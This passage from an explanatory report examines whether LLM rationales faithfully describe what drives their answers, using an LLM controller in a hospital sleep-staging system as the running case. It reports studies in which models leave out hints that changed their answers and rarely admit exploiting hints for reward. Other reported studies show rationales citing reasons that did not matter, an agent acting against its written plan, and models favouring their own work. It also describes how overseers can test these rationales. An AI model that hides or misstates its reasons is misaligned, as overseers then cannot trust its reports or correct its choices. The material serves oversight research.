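Here V is the share of matching answers without the step and Q is the share with it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both sentences read like routine self-checks. The first didn't change the probability of the final answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to a wrong sign.

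Du and colleagues then asked LLM judges to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable judges beat a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum that measurement noise allows. Training a judge for the task helped a lot on traces that ended in a wrong answer, and much less on traces that ended in a right one. The study used small models solving mathematics problems and had no human participants, but a physician who reads a rationale has no more evidence than such a judge. The measure gives a step a score of zero if the model would write the same check in every continuation, even when the answer depends on that step.

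### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023, researchers give the model a reason to change its answer and check whether its explanation mentions that reason. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, which affected the final answers but appeared in none of the explanations. The feature could be an answer suggested by a supposed authority or a pattern in the position of the right answers.

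In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a recent version of the hint test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to a wrong option. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, because the hint had evidently influenced those answers, and used another LLM to judge whether each reasoning trace acknowledged the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of those cases in which the trace did.

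The hints came from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). As Young reports, that paper found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. It also found that when training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Young's own rates were higher, at 69.7% overall, and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. Size explained little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered more:

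| Hint | Cases where it changed the answer | Acknowledged in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorized access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

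These percentages vary with the test and the scoring method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, probably in part because Young worded the hints more explicitly. A second way of scoring the same transcripts raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

By 2025 Anthropic had stopped relying on the test because its newer models seemed to have largely stopped using hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post about an experiment run with Redwood Research's automated research software, disputes this. All 30 models in the experiment, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still followed wrong hints some of the time. The GPT-5.6 models followed them relatively often and rarely mentioned it. The choice of judge also affected the results, with Claude 3 Opus finding much less faithfulness than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same transcripts.

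All 30 models were also less likely to acknowledge a correct hint than an incorrect one. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it shrank to about 20 when the post counted bare mentions of the hint or left out questions the model could sometimes solve unaided. People supervising a competent controller may therefore get explanations that leave out good information that shaped its proposals.

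Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's computation runs in parallel across many components, so any account in sentences has to leave things out. In their experiments with three small models, at least 80% of the traces for hint-driven answers did not mention the hint, yet many of those traces passed other tests of faithfulness. They also sampled several answers to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it reached almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. With the metadata hint, sampling more traces hardly raised the chance of a mention.

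The distinction is fair, but the 90% figure makes the model's explanations look more complete than they are. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time, but a physician usually gets one rationale per proposal. For steering, a rationale that omits the decisive reason fails in much the same way as one that gives a false reason, because the physician will correct something that didn't matter.

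### When the model can't do without the trace

A model can follow a hint that says "the answer is A" without writing anything down. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, builds on this point in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It chose mathematics problems that a model had failed in all of ten attempts and added clues to the answer. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as solving a brainteaser in an email and adding four. METR measured how often each model could decode a clue without writing, and kept only clues that the model could decode reliably with writing.

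In 21,272 runs with clues that needed written reasoning, METR found three in which the model plausibly hid both the steps and its use of the clue. A separate LLM that didn't see the clue judged from the trace whether the model had used one. It flagged 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without.

METR got these results with a looser definition of faithfulness, which counted a trace as faithful if the model either admitted using the clue or wrote out the major steps of working it out. In an example METR invented, a model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and gives the answer the clue pointed to. This counts as faithful because the calculation is there, even though the dream is a nonsensical source for it. When METR required models to admit using the clue, they were unreliable even with hard clues. METR also used an unnatural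 prompt to make the models use the clues, which they often ignored otherwise.

According to Du and colleagues' summary, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly concluded in 2025 that a model's reasoning traces tend to be faithful when the model can't perform well without them.

You can test this need more directly by tampering with the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) treats such dependence as a requirement, and counts a step as irrelevant if you can replace it with its negation and get the same answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues truncated traces and inserted mistakes into them. Young reports that they found the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks.

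*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) linked that variation to difficulty. Jia and Mu took questions a model had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy on these sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

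Jia and Mu attribute almost all of the explained variation to difficulty, but the kind of error also seems to matter. On multistep arithmetic, altered numbers carried through to the answer in 64.5% of cases, while false statements written in words did so in at most 24.2%. A low rate could mean that the model ignored its trace, or that it noticed the error and corrected it, which is a good use of a trace. A model trained for reasoning carried fewer errors through than the others.

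Even when an answer depends on the trace, the trace may not report everything that led to the answer. Jia and Mu measured whether the text constrains the answer, which is separate from whether it describes the computation that produced the text. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) similarly cautions that choosing tasks this way, while it makes a trace more informative, doesn't guarantee that the model put all of its relevant computation into words.

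### Predicting the model's next answer

For a physician, a useful explanation is one that shows what the controller would do in a slightly different case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a test for 18 models. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Another LLM, the predictor, then guesses what the first model will answer about a real patient who differs in at most two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

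NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the percentage by which an explanation reduces a predictor's error rate. If the predictor is right 75% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it, the NSG is 0.07/0.25, or 28%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics, the models scored between 11% and 37%.

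Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men.

They also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. NSG was consistently higher with the model's own explanation, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But for the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones, so a model that had no access to how the decision was made could still provide nearly nine-tenths of the benefit. This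 is either because LLMs reason alike or because any sensible account of an answer helps a predictor.

A physician could therefore learn something about how a controller behaves from a rationale that doesn't report its reasoning. Such a rationale helps the physician anticipate ordinary proposals. It helps less when the controller does something odd, because an explanation not drawn from the controller's own reasoning would be wrong there too.

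Another way to find out what drives an answer is to change the input and see whether the answer changes, without relying on the model's explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this automatically. For example, the software found that Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When it renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. An investigation like this involved 5 to 15 experiments and cost one or two dollars.

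Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results. The models became better at answering yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change their behaviour, even for kinds of prompts they hadn't trained on. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. A narrow what-if question may therefore be better to ask a controller than "why?", although anyone who can rerun the controller with the change can observe the answer directly.

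### Traces, justifications and summaries

A model writes its reasoning trace before the answer, so the trace can affect the answer. A justification written after the answer can't have affected it, but may still correctly describe what led to it. A summary of a hidden trace may omit the decisive step even if the trace contained it.

A reader can't tell from the order of the text whether a rationale led to the design or was written afterwards to justify it. Even if the rationale appears above the proposed code in the controller's output, it is a justification if the model had already chosen the design in a hidden trace. In the sleep system, the physician would find the rationale in the manifest, as finished text that the controller wrote for the record.

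A model's final answer can leave out much of what appears in its reasoning trace. When Young searched for keywords related to the hints, they appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suspects that models suppress acknowledgement of the hints. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer and didn't ask what had influenced them. A controller that has to give reasons might disclose more, but a physician who sees only the final text can't tell whether it has left anything out.

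Domain experts often can't read the full reasoning trace instead. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* notes that the newer Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models it tested show only a summary. A hospital that uses one of these models as its controller will usually get a finished rationale and at most a summary of the trace.

It's unclear how much this matters to the reader in ordinary cases. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared step-by-step reasoning with reasons the model gave after answering. People and LLM judges predicted answers to changed questions better with explanations than without. For the judges, the order made almost no difference. The weaker judge gained an average of 30.2 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and 31.5 with later reasons, and the stronger one gained 14.9 and 15.6. The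 models were old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3) and the questions were general knowledge. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they used traces instead of the explanations meant for users. The kind of text probably matters most when the model was influenced by something it had no obvious reason to mention, as in the hint tests.

### Comparing the account with what happens inside

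Researchers who can examine a model's activations, the numbers its components pass to each other while it works, have more direct evidence. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how those components contributed to particular answers. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that they found differences between faithful and fabricated reasoning. Jia and Mu consider this tracing more conclusive than tests from the outside, but too laborious for more than individual examples.

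Other researchers alter a model's activations and ask it whether it detects the change. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), eight models from seven developers did no better than guessing at telling real interventions from sham ones. Simple classifiers that read the same activations detected the intervention with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0% in two tests, where guessing would give 50%. The activations therefore contained information that was missing from the models' reports. A model trained specifically to report such interventions did so almost perfectly, so the failure isn't inevitable.

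*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), by contrast, presents evidence that a model can report on its own internal state. It identifies internal components that causally influence whether a model reports an intervention and where in the text the model places it. The model had no earlier output to guess from, so its report had to come from its internal state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) is more sceptical about related work in which models learn to describe their own activations. A model may explain itself better than another model can simply because it already works in its own internal format, which need not involve anything like introspection.

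None of this comes close to showing that a model can explain why it preferred one network design to another, which is much harder than noticing an artificial disturbance. If models without special training often fail at the simpler task, their unprompted accounts of their reasons need other evidence to support them.

Reading a model's activations isn't a ready substitute for reading its stated reasons. Karvonen and colleagues gave an LLM three tools that translate activations into descriptions or lists of concepts, and asked it to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. With any of the tools, its predictions were no better than those it made from the transcript. The descriptions often mentioned both the relevant input and the behaviour, but those from one tool said that the input caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The tools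 had worked in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk. A hospital that rents its controller from an outside company couldn't use them anyway, because it has no access to the activations.

### When a rationale deserves more or less trust

The METR results give more reason to trust a proposal if the model couldn't have reached it without working it out in writing. The REM proposal probably didn't need written working, because a strong LLM can find the lowest of five scores and recall that muscles are slack in REM sleep without writing anything, and it may know amplitude features from published code. A proposal that depends on comparing thirty cycles of results, with the calculation shown, deserves more trust. The physician should still ask for the working, since the METR findings are about traces, and a finished rationale may leave out the calculation.

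Agreement from the controller warrants caution. In Young's test, models were least likely to acknowledge the influence of a professor's opinion or of an earlier answer attributed to them. A controller encounters both kinds of influence, because it rereads its own earlier rationales in the manifest, and a physician may have remarked that the chin sensor looks weak. If the next rationale identifies the chin sensor as the problem and cites only the scores, the physician could mistake a repetition of their own remark for independent confirmation. It would be safer for the physician to get the controller's diagnosis before offering an opinion.

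Uncertainty is another warning sign. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that models' final answers were less faithful to the reasoning before them when the models were less certain of those answers. The rank correlation between certainty and faithfulness ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across all the models and data sets tested, where 1 would be a perfect match. An engineer can get a rough idea of a controller's uncertainty by giving it the same files several times. If it proposes amplitude features the first time, a wider network the second and a different sensor the third, its reasons for any one of these choices deserve little weight. The same paper found no consistent link between faithfulness and whether the answer was correct, so a proposal that raises the score may still come with reasons that didn't drive it.

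A rationale is best supported when changing the stated reason changes the proposal. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for this dependence in the history of an LLM agent, a model that uses tools over many steps. They reveal the history piece by piece and record how much each piece raises the probability of the action the agent took. Within the most influential pieces, they delete single sentences to see whether the probability falls, and test whether each sentence is enough by itself to support the action. In one case, a customer asked about a late delivery and the agent issued a refund. The method traced the refund to a stored memory that refunds had earned high scores. The method was tested on only eight constructed cases with one older model, so its reliability isn't established, and it needs probabilities that an outside provider may not supply. But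 a controller also acts on a stored history of what scored well, and an engineer can alter that history and compare the resulting proposals, as permuted-feedback tests do.

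## Testing whether the controller acts on the reasons it gives

The controller often cites past results in its rationales. For example, it might write that wider networks helped the EEG models, so it will widen the EOG model. If that is the real reason, the controller should choose differently when the record shows that wider networks didn't help. A permuted-feedback test checks this across a whole search. An engineer shuffles the past results among the designs, so that each design is listed with another design's score. The best, worst and average scores stay the same, but the scores no longer show which designs are good. If the controller does just as well with the shuffled record, it was not benefiting from the true one.

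### Shuffled results in a search for genes

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, ran this test on searches for genes instead of network designs. A laboratory can switch off one gene in a cell and measure the effect, such as a change in how much of an immune signal the cell produces. Genes with a large effect count as hits. There are more than 18,000 candidates, so the choice of which to try matters. Gupta and colleagues used an existing system in which an LLM reflects on the results so far, writes a research plan and lists the next genes. The LLM chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, and the outcomes came from experiments that laboratories had already completed. In the control condition, the LLM received outcomes that belonged to other genes.

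Claude 3.5 Sonnet found these numbers of hits, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | Hits in the dataset | Found with true results | Found with shuffled results |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 654 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| IFNG | 920 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| Carnevale | 943 | 43.8 | 42.0 |
| Sanchez | 924 | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| Sanchez Down | 924 | 51.8 | 57.6 |

Two smaller models showed the same pattern. Across the three models and five datasets, the shuffled results did better in nine of fifteen comparisons.

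Claude did better than chance on most of these datasets, though not on the Sanchez data. A random choice of 640 genes would contain about 33 of the IFNG hits, and Claude found more than twice as many, presumably because it had learned in training which genes tend to matter. The true results were also useful. Linear UCB, a classical method that represented the genes only by numbers taken from the small model Llama 3.1 8B, found 72 IFNG hits by learning from the results, compared with 44 for Llama itself.

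The LLM wrote a reflection on the results in every round, but its success didn't depend on whether those results were real. The model may have ignored the results when it picked genes. Or it may have followed them to different genes that were no better, in which case its reflections could be faithful even though the evidence gave it no advantage. Gupta and colleagues report how many hits the model found but not how much its choices overlapped between real and fake results, so their data can't show which happened. A physician who corrected a misread score would notice the difference. A controller that ignores results wouldn't change its proposal, while one that follows them without benefit would make a different proposal of about the same quality.

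### Newer models use the results, a little

Later work has partly overturned this finding. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) collected 1,389 CRISPR screens, which are experiments that alter many genes and record which ones affect a trait. They held back 20 recent screens and let LLMs choose 100 genes in each of ten rounds. Some runs gave the model the outcomes of earlier rounds, and others listed only the genes it had already tried.

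Every LLM tested this way did worse without the outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many hits as random choice with the outcomes and 4.38 times as many without them. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 4.00 and 3.65. Since random choice scores 1, both models kept about 90% of their advantage over chance when they had no outcomes.

For comparison, Edwards and colleagues trained a small network to learn from outcomes. In one screen, 24 of the first 300 genes were hits, and the network used these results to reorder its remaining candidates. Its next batch contained 11 hits, instead of the 7 it would have found without that information. The best system in the study used an LLM for the first three rounds and this network for the rest, which fits the idea that the LLM's strength is its prior knowledge.

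Edwards and colleagues also cite a study by Wainrib and colleagues, who found that sufficiently capable LLMs benefit substantially from feedback. Wainrib and colleagues randomized the hits in their control condition, as Gupta and colleagues had done, while Edwards and colleagues left them out. False results can mislead a model that relies on feedback, so randomizing the hits should hurt its performance more than omitting them. The substantial effect that Wainrib and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the modest one that Edwards and colleagues found.

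*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) points out that both shuffling studies used completed screens and gave the model no option to measure a gene again. A controller that trains networks can rerun a design from a different random start to find out whether a good score was luck. These studies provide no evidence on whether an LLM would do so before citing the score as a reason.

### A diagnostic report compared with a single number

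Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, test a controller whose task is closer to the sleep system's than choosing genes is. The controller, Claude Opus 5, edits a small model that predicts how well variants of a protein work. They replayed 36 sets of existing laboratory measurements, called assays. Each run started with 96 measured variants and added 96 more in each of six rounds. Before each round, the controller received a report with the model's score and its margin of error, the model's errors by group, and how well its uncertainty estimates matched its errors. The controller could then change 15 settings, including the rule for choosing which variants to measure next.

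Zeng and Luo measured how well the model ranked variants it had never been given, using a transformed rank correlation where higher is better. When the LLM controlled everything, it did no better than random edits (difference −0.008, 95% interval −0.034 to 0.018). When the software picked the measurements at random and the LLM edited only the model, its edits raised the score by 0.043 over no edits and improved it on 31 of the 36 assays. This second arrangement resembles the sleep system, where the recordings are fixed and the controller only redesigns models.

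They then tested whether the diagnostic report mattered. Replacing it with a single score changed the mean ranking by only 0.0006, and keeping the first round's recommendation throughout did about as well as asking again in every round. The default settings could have been improved, since a later search found better ones for 32 of the 36 assays. Zeng and Luo stress that failing to detect a difference doesn't establish equivalence. They ran these comparisons only with the LLM in control of the measurements, so it remains open whether the report helps in the arrangement where the edits worked.

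The controller's written justifications are as informative as the scores. For one protein, the controller with the full report noted that the model's uncertainty was only weakly correlated with its errors (0.278), so it rejected any rule based on uncertainty and spread the next measurements widely. In other runs on the same protein, the controller received only the single score, which gave it no information about uncertainty. It wrote that uncertainty estimates from 96 examples can't be trusted yet, and also spread the measurements widely.

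The rest of the advice hardly differed either. Zeng and Luo print three first-round justifications with the report and three with the single score. In all six, the controller penalized complexity more strongly, averaged several models, fitted ranks instead of raw values and spread the measurements. This may be good advice for anyone with 96 examples, and we can't judge from six first-round justifications how specific the later ones were. But a reader of the version with the correlation would naturally think that the controller made its choice because of the 0.278, when it apparently makes the same choice without it. The zero in the REM rationale could also have made no difference to the controller's choice.

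### A hundred experiments in one log

A reader can also compare what a controller wrote with what it did next. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) provides an unusually complete record for this comparison. One LLM ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks to improve an image classifier. Safdar and Saadeldin chose an unusual type of network so that the LLM couldn't rely on well-known recipes. Before each experiment, the LLM logged its motivation, the source of the idea, the exact change and the cost. Afterwards, it logged the result and a short interpretation. If a change improved the best design so far, the LLM kept it. Otherwise, it returned to the previous best design.

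| Phase | Task | New from the human team | Changes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small images, 10 classes | Research question, budget and working rules | 36% |
| 1b | The same | Access to literature, permission to change code, duty to cite a source or declare the idea its own | 38% |
| 2 | Small images, 100 classes | Larger network, advice to retune the training settings | 32% |
| 3 | ImageNet, a large photo collection | Demand for bold structural ideas, five example directions | 12% |

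These rates don't show how uneven the progress was. The first change brought 21 of the 27 percentage points gained on the 10-class images. The agent kept nine of its first 13 proposals but only six of the next 29, with an average gain of 0.17 points. Several later successes were gains of 0.01 points, and Safdar and Saadeldin didn't repeat every accepted run from other random starts, so some of these gains are probably noise.

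The agent's actions differed most clearly from its stated reasoning near the end of the project. It had found a modest improvement with a compressed form of attention, the calculation by which parts of the network exchange information. Its next five proposals were small variations on that design, and all five failed. During this stretch, the agent repeatedly wrote that the approach was exhausted and called for a switch to a "fundamentally different operator family", meaning a different kind of calculation, but then proposed another variation. Its sixth proposal did use a different structure, but it also failed, and the team ended the project.

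Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the working rules. An agent that works from one current design and keeps a change only if it immediately improves the score will tend to make small changes, whatever it writes about large ones. They attribute a smaller part to the LLM, which became cautious after a bold idea failed, even when the rules allowed it to try another. This division is their interpretation of a single run, which they did not compare with runs under other rules.

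The human interventions fit that reading. The long plateau in phase 1 ended when the team gave the agent access to published work, let it change the code and required a source for each idea. The share of proposals that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and the share that succeeded rose from 21% on the plateau to 38%. Because the team made several changes at once, nobody can tell which of them ended the plateau. In phase 2 the team noticed another plateau and told the agent to prefer structural changes over adjusting settings. The team changed what the agent could do and had to do, but never picked an experiment or interpreted a result.

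The log also shows that past results may not hold on a new task. Three training choices had the opposite effect after the move from 10 classes to 100. One of them, blending pairs of training images, lowered accuracy on the first task and raised it on the second. The agent kept the old settings until people told it to retune. A rationale that accurately cited the earlier result would still have been wrong about the new task.

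A physician could make the same comparison in the sleep system without technical help. If the rationale in one cycle recommends leaving the chin sensor alone and the next instruction file names an EMG model, the plan didn't determine the action. A new result in between can justify the change, so the physician should check for one. In the case above, every new result had strengthened the argument for moving on.

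Software can tie the written hypotheses more closely to the experiments. *FGSS-BO* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimizer in which an LLM must give each hypothesis an identifier, its evidence, a specific change and the expected direction of the effect. An ordinary program checks these entries and counts a result for or against a hypothesis only if the experiment changed little else. This makes the record much easier to audit. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the feedback to this record, the final result was worse on average but average progress along the way was better, and both differences were within the range of chance. They used GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model, so a stronger one might make better use of the record.

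### Reasoning trained with rewards

One could instead train a controller to reason well about its choices. In *Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with a small LLM, Qwen3-8B. They wrote every design as a string of digits, where each digit stands for one choice, such as a type of layer. The model receives the digit strings and scores of past designs, reasons in writing and picks the most promising candidate from a list. Training rewarded it for picking the best candidate and for presenting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

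Neither reward depends on whether the reasoning accurately explains the choice. A model can write a paragraph of irrelevant but well-formatted text, choose correctly, and still earn full marks. The accuracy reward may still favour useful reasoning, because the model writes its reasoning before choosing and this can help it choose correctly. This is plausible and could be tested.

Hu and colleagues don't report such a test. They sorted Qwen's reasoning from 2,500 search steps on each of two tasks into six strategies, such as making a small change to a good design or relying on a particular digit in a particular position. They found that the mix of strategies changed as the search went on, and present this as insight into how their searcher makes decisions. But their main results come from a different model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, which picks candidates without writing out any reasoning. They call Qwen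 a "faithful proxy" for it because the two perform equally well.

This is a weak basis for the claim. Jacovi and Goldberg had already questioned the assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason alike, and here we know only that the two models reach similar final accuracy. In one benchmark comparison, the designs they found scored 72.96% and 73.13%, while random search, which involves no reasoning, scored 72.07%.

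The missing experiment would be simple. If the model writes that a 3 in the fifth position marks good designs, a researcher can change "fifth" to "second", let the model continue from there and check whether its pick follows the altered text. Because the designs are written as digit strings, a reader can also check the claim about the fifth position against the listed scores by counting.

### Changing one score

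A full permuted-feedback test of the sleep system would take a lot of computation, because every search needs 30 cycles of training. Asking the controller only for its next proposal takes far less, since nobody has to train the proposed model. Comparing proposals also shows whether the controller's choices change, which the number of hits in the gene experiments could not show.

The engineer first saves everything the controller had received when it wrote the REM rationale, including its instructions, the results file and the manifest. In a copy, the engineer changes the EMG model's F1 for REM from zero to 0.50, a believable value for a chin signal. The engineer also changes the precision and recall to match, and updates any mention of the old score in the manifest, so that the controller doesn't receive contradictory evidence. Everything else stays the same.

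The engineer then requests 40 proposals for each version, using a fresh session for every proposal. One proposal per version would prove little, because an LLM can give different answers to the same input. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the same approach to find which step caused an LLM agent to fail. The software replaces one observation, reruns the agent many times and compares how often each outcome occurs. Shah also reruns steps unchanged to measure how much the outcome varies by itself. In the sleep example, this means requesting a second batch of 40 proposals from the original files. Alternating between the versions also helps, so that an update by the provider halfway through doesn't affect only one of them.

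Counting is easy because the instruction file names the binary model to replace. Suppose 30 of the 40 proposals target the EMG model for REM when its score is zero, and 12 of 40 do so when its score is 0.50. The shares are 75% and 30%, a difference of 45 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.75 × 0.25/40 + 0.30 × 0.70/40) = 0.10

The 95% margin is about 20 points, so the low score raised the share by between 25 and 65 points. In this case the zero did influence the choice of model, as the rationale implies.

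If the second count were 28 instead of 12, the difference would shrink to 5 points with the same margin, so the true effect could be anywhere from −15 to 25 points. That would cast doubt on the rationale without refuting it. With 40 proposals per version, an engineer has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 30 points or more. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 400 proposals per version.

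A small difference can also arise when the controller has more than one sufficient reason. The REM rationale includes both the combined model's weakness on REM and the EMG model's zero. If either alone would have led to the same proposal, changing only one has no effect, even though both matter. The engineer can check this by raising the combined model's REM score too, first alone and then together with the EMG score. The engineer can also change a score that isn't in the rationale, such as the EOG model's score for N3. If that shifts the proposals just as much, the rationale is missing something important.

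All of this applies to one saved cycle and one version of the LLM. An engineer who wants to know whether the controller's rationales are generally reliable has to repeat the test on several cycles, preferably chosen at random rather than because the rationale looked suspicious.

### Replacing the names with codes

Even a large effect doesn't prove that the controller reasoned as it wrote. It may pick the lowest number in the file and add the physiology to make a better explanation. To find out how much the proposal depends on textbook knowledge, the engineer can replace the names of sensors and stages with codes and leave the scores unchanged. EMG becomes "sensor C" and REM becomes "class 4" everywhere, including in file names and code comments.

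The engineer repeats both versions with the codes and also counts how many proposals use amplitude features. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Names | EMG score for REM | Proposals that target this model | Of these, with amplitude features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 30 of 40 | 27 |
| Real | 0.50 | 12 of 40 | 11 |
| Codes | 0 | 29 of 40 | 4 |
| Codes | 0.50 | 3 of 40 | 0 |

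A random choice among the fifteen binary models would pick the EMG model for REM about three times in 40. The controller picks it about that often when codes replace the names and the model's score is unremarkable. A score of zero leads the controller to this model with or without the names, but it rarely proposes amplitude features unless the names show that the sensor measures muscle. The names alone also lead to some proposals, since with an unremarkable score the controller picks this model 12 times when it sees the names, instead of three.

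These results would support the rationale fairly well, since the controller gives the score as its reason for choosing the model and muscle tone as its reason for choosing the features. Textbook knowledge is acceptable in a proposal, and a physician can judge it better than any other part. It becomes a problem when the controller presents it as a finding from this hospital's data.

Even with the codes, an LLM might recognize sleep staging from the five classes and 30-second intervals. The engineer can check this by asking the controller, in a separate session, to identify the kind of data. If it answers correctly, the test will underestimate how much the proposals depend on textbook knowledge.

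It is harder to tell whether the amplitude features came from the physiology or from remembered code, because hiding the name "EMG" removes both. The physician can help by pointing out that the home recordings already store the chin signal as an amplitude. The engineer adds this fact to the original files and draws another 40 proposals. Most of them should now use the stored values directly if the controller is reasoning about the signal, whereas a controller that is repeating remembered code will keep proposing to extract an amplitude from a raw signal.

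The controller might also change its proposals just because a person told it something. The engineer can check for this by running one more version with a statement that the files contradict, such as a claim that the chin signal has 100 values per second when the file lists one per second. If the controller accepts this false statement as readily as the true one, it is just deferring to the physician.

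## What the model's critiques of its own proposals are worth

Rerunning a controller dozens of times takes an engineer. A critique is easier to get, because an LLM writes down what is wrong with the proposal and the overseer receives both texts. Systems do this in three common ways. The controller may review its own proposal, in the same session or a new one. A separate LLM may review it, sometimes one from another developer. Or an LLM may read an error message or test result from running the code, and then revise the code. The sleep system uses the third method for simple bugs.

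### A second look without new information

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that LLMs can't verify their own plans and need outside programs to do it. One of their examples was graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours. GPT-4 did worse when it criticized its own colourings than when it kept its first answer, because it failed to recognize correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones.

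Newer results are better, at least where the model can check the answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had models revisit their answers without outside feedback. On logic puzzles with explicit conditions, this removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so its accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%.

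An LLM controller can check the F1 score quoted in its proposal against the results file, but it has no similar way to check whether amplitude features will improve the model. If it reverses its prediction about those features when critiquing the proposal, the reversal is therefore weak evidence of whether they will help.

It also matters where the error appears. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a model's own output or in the user's message, and defined the model's blind spot as

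1 − (accuracy with the error in its own output / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when an error is presented as someone else's, but only 28% of the time when the same error is in its own answer, has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap in the 14 models, so they could often correct errors that they had let stand. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, similarly found that models rate their own faulty code more favourably than they rate the same code in a fresh context.

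Both results favour reviewing the proposal in a new session and presenting it as somebody else's. But this doesn't help much with the errors that matter most, which are those that models have really made, not planted ones. When Tsui presented such errors as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11%.

### Models that prefer their own answers

A separate critic avoids some of this, but many LLMs also rank their own work higher than other models do. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from physicians and then rank all eight anonymized answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was nearly three places.

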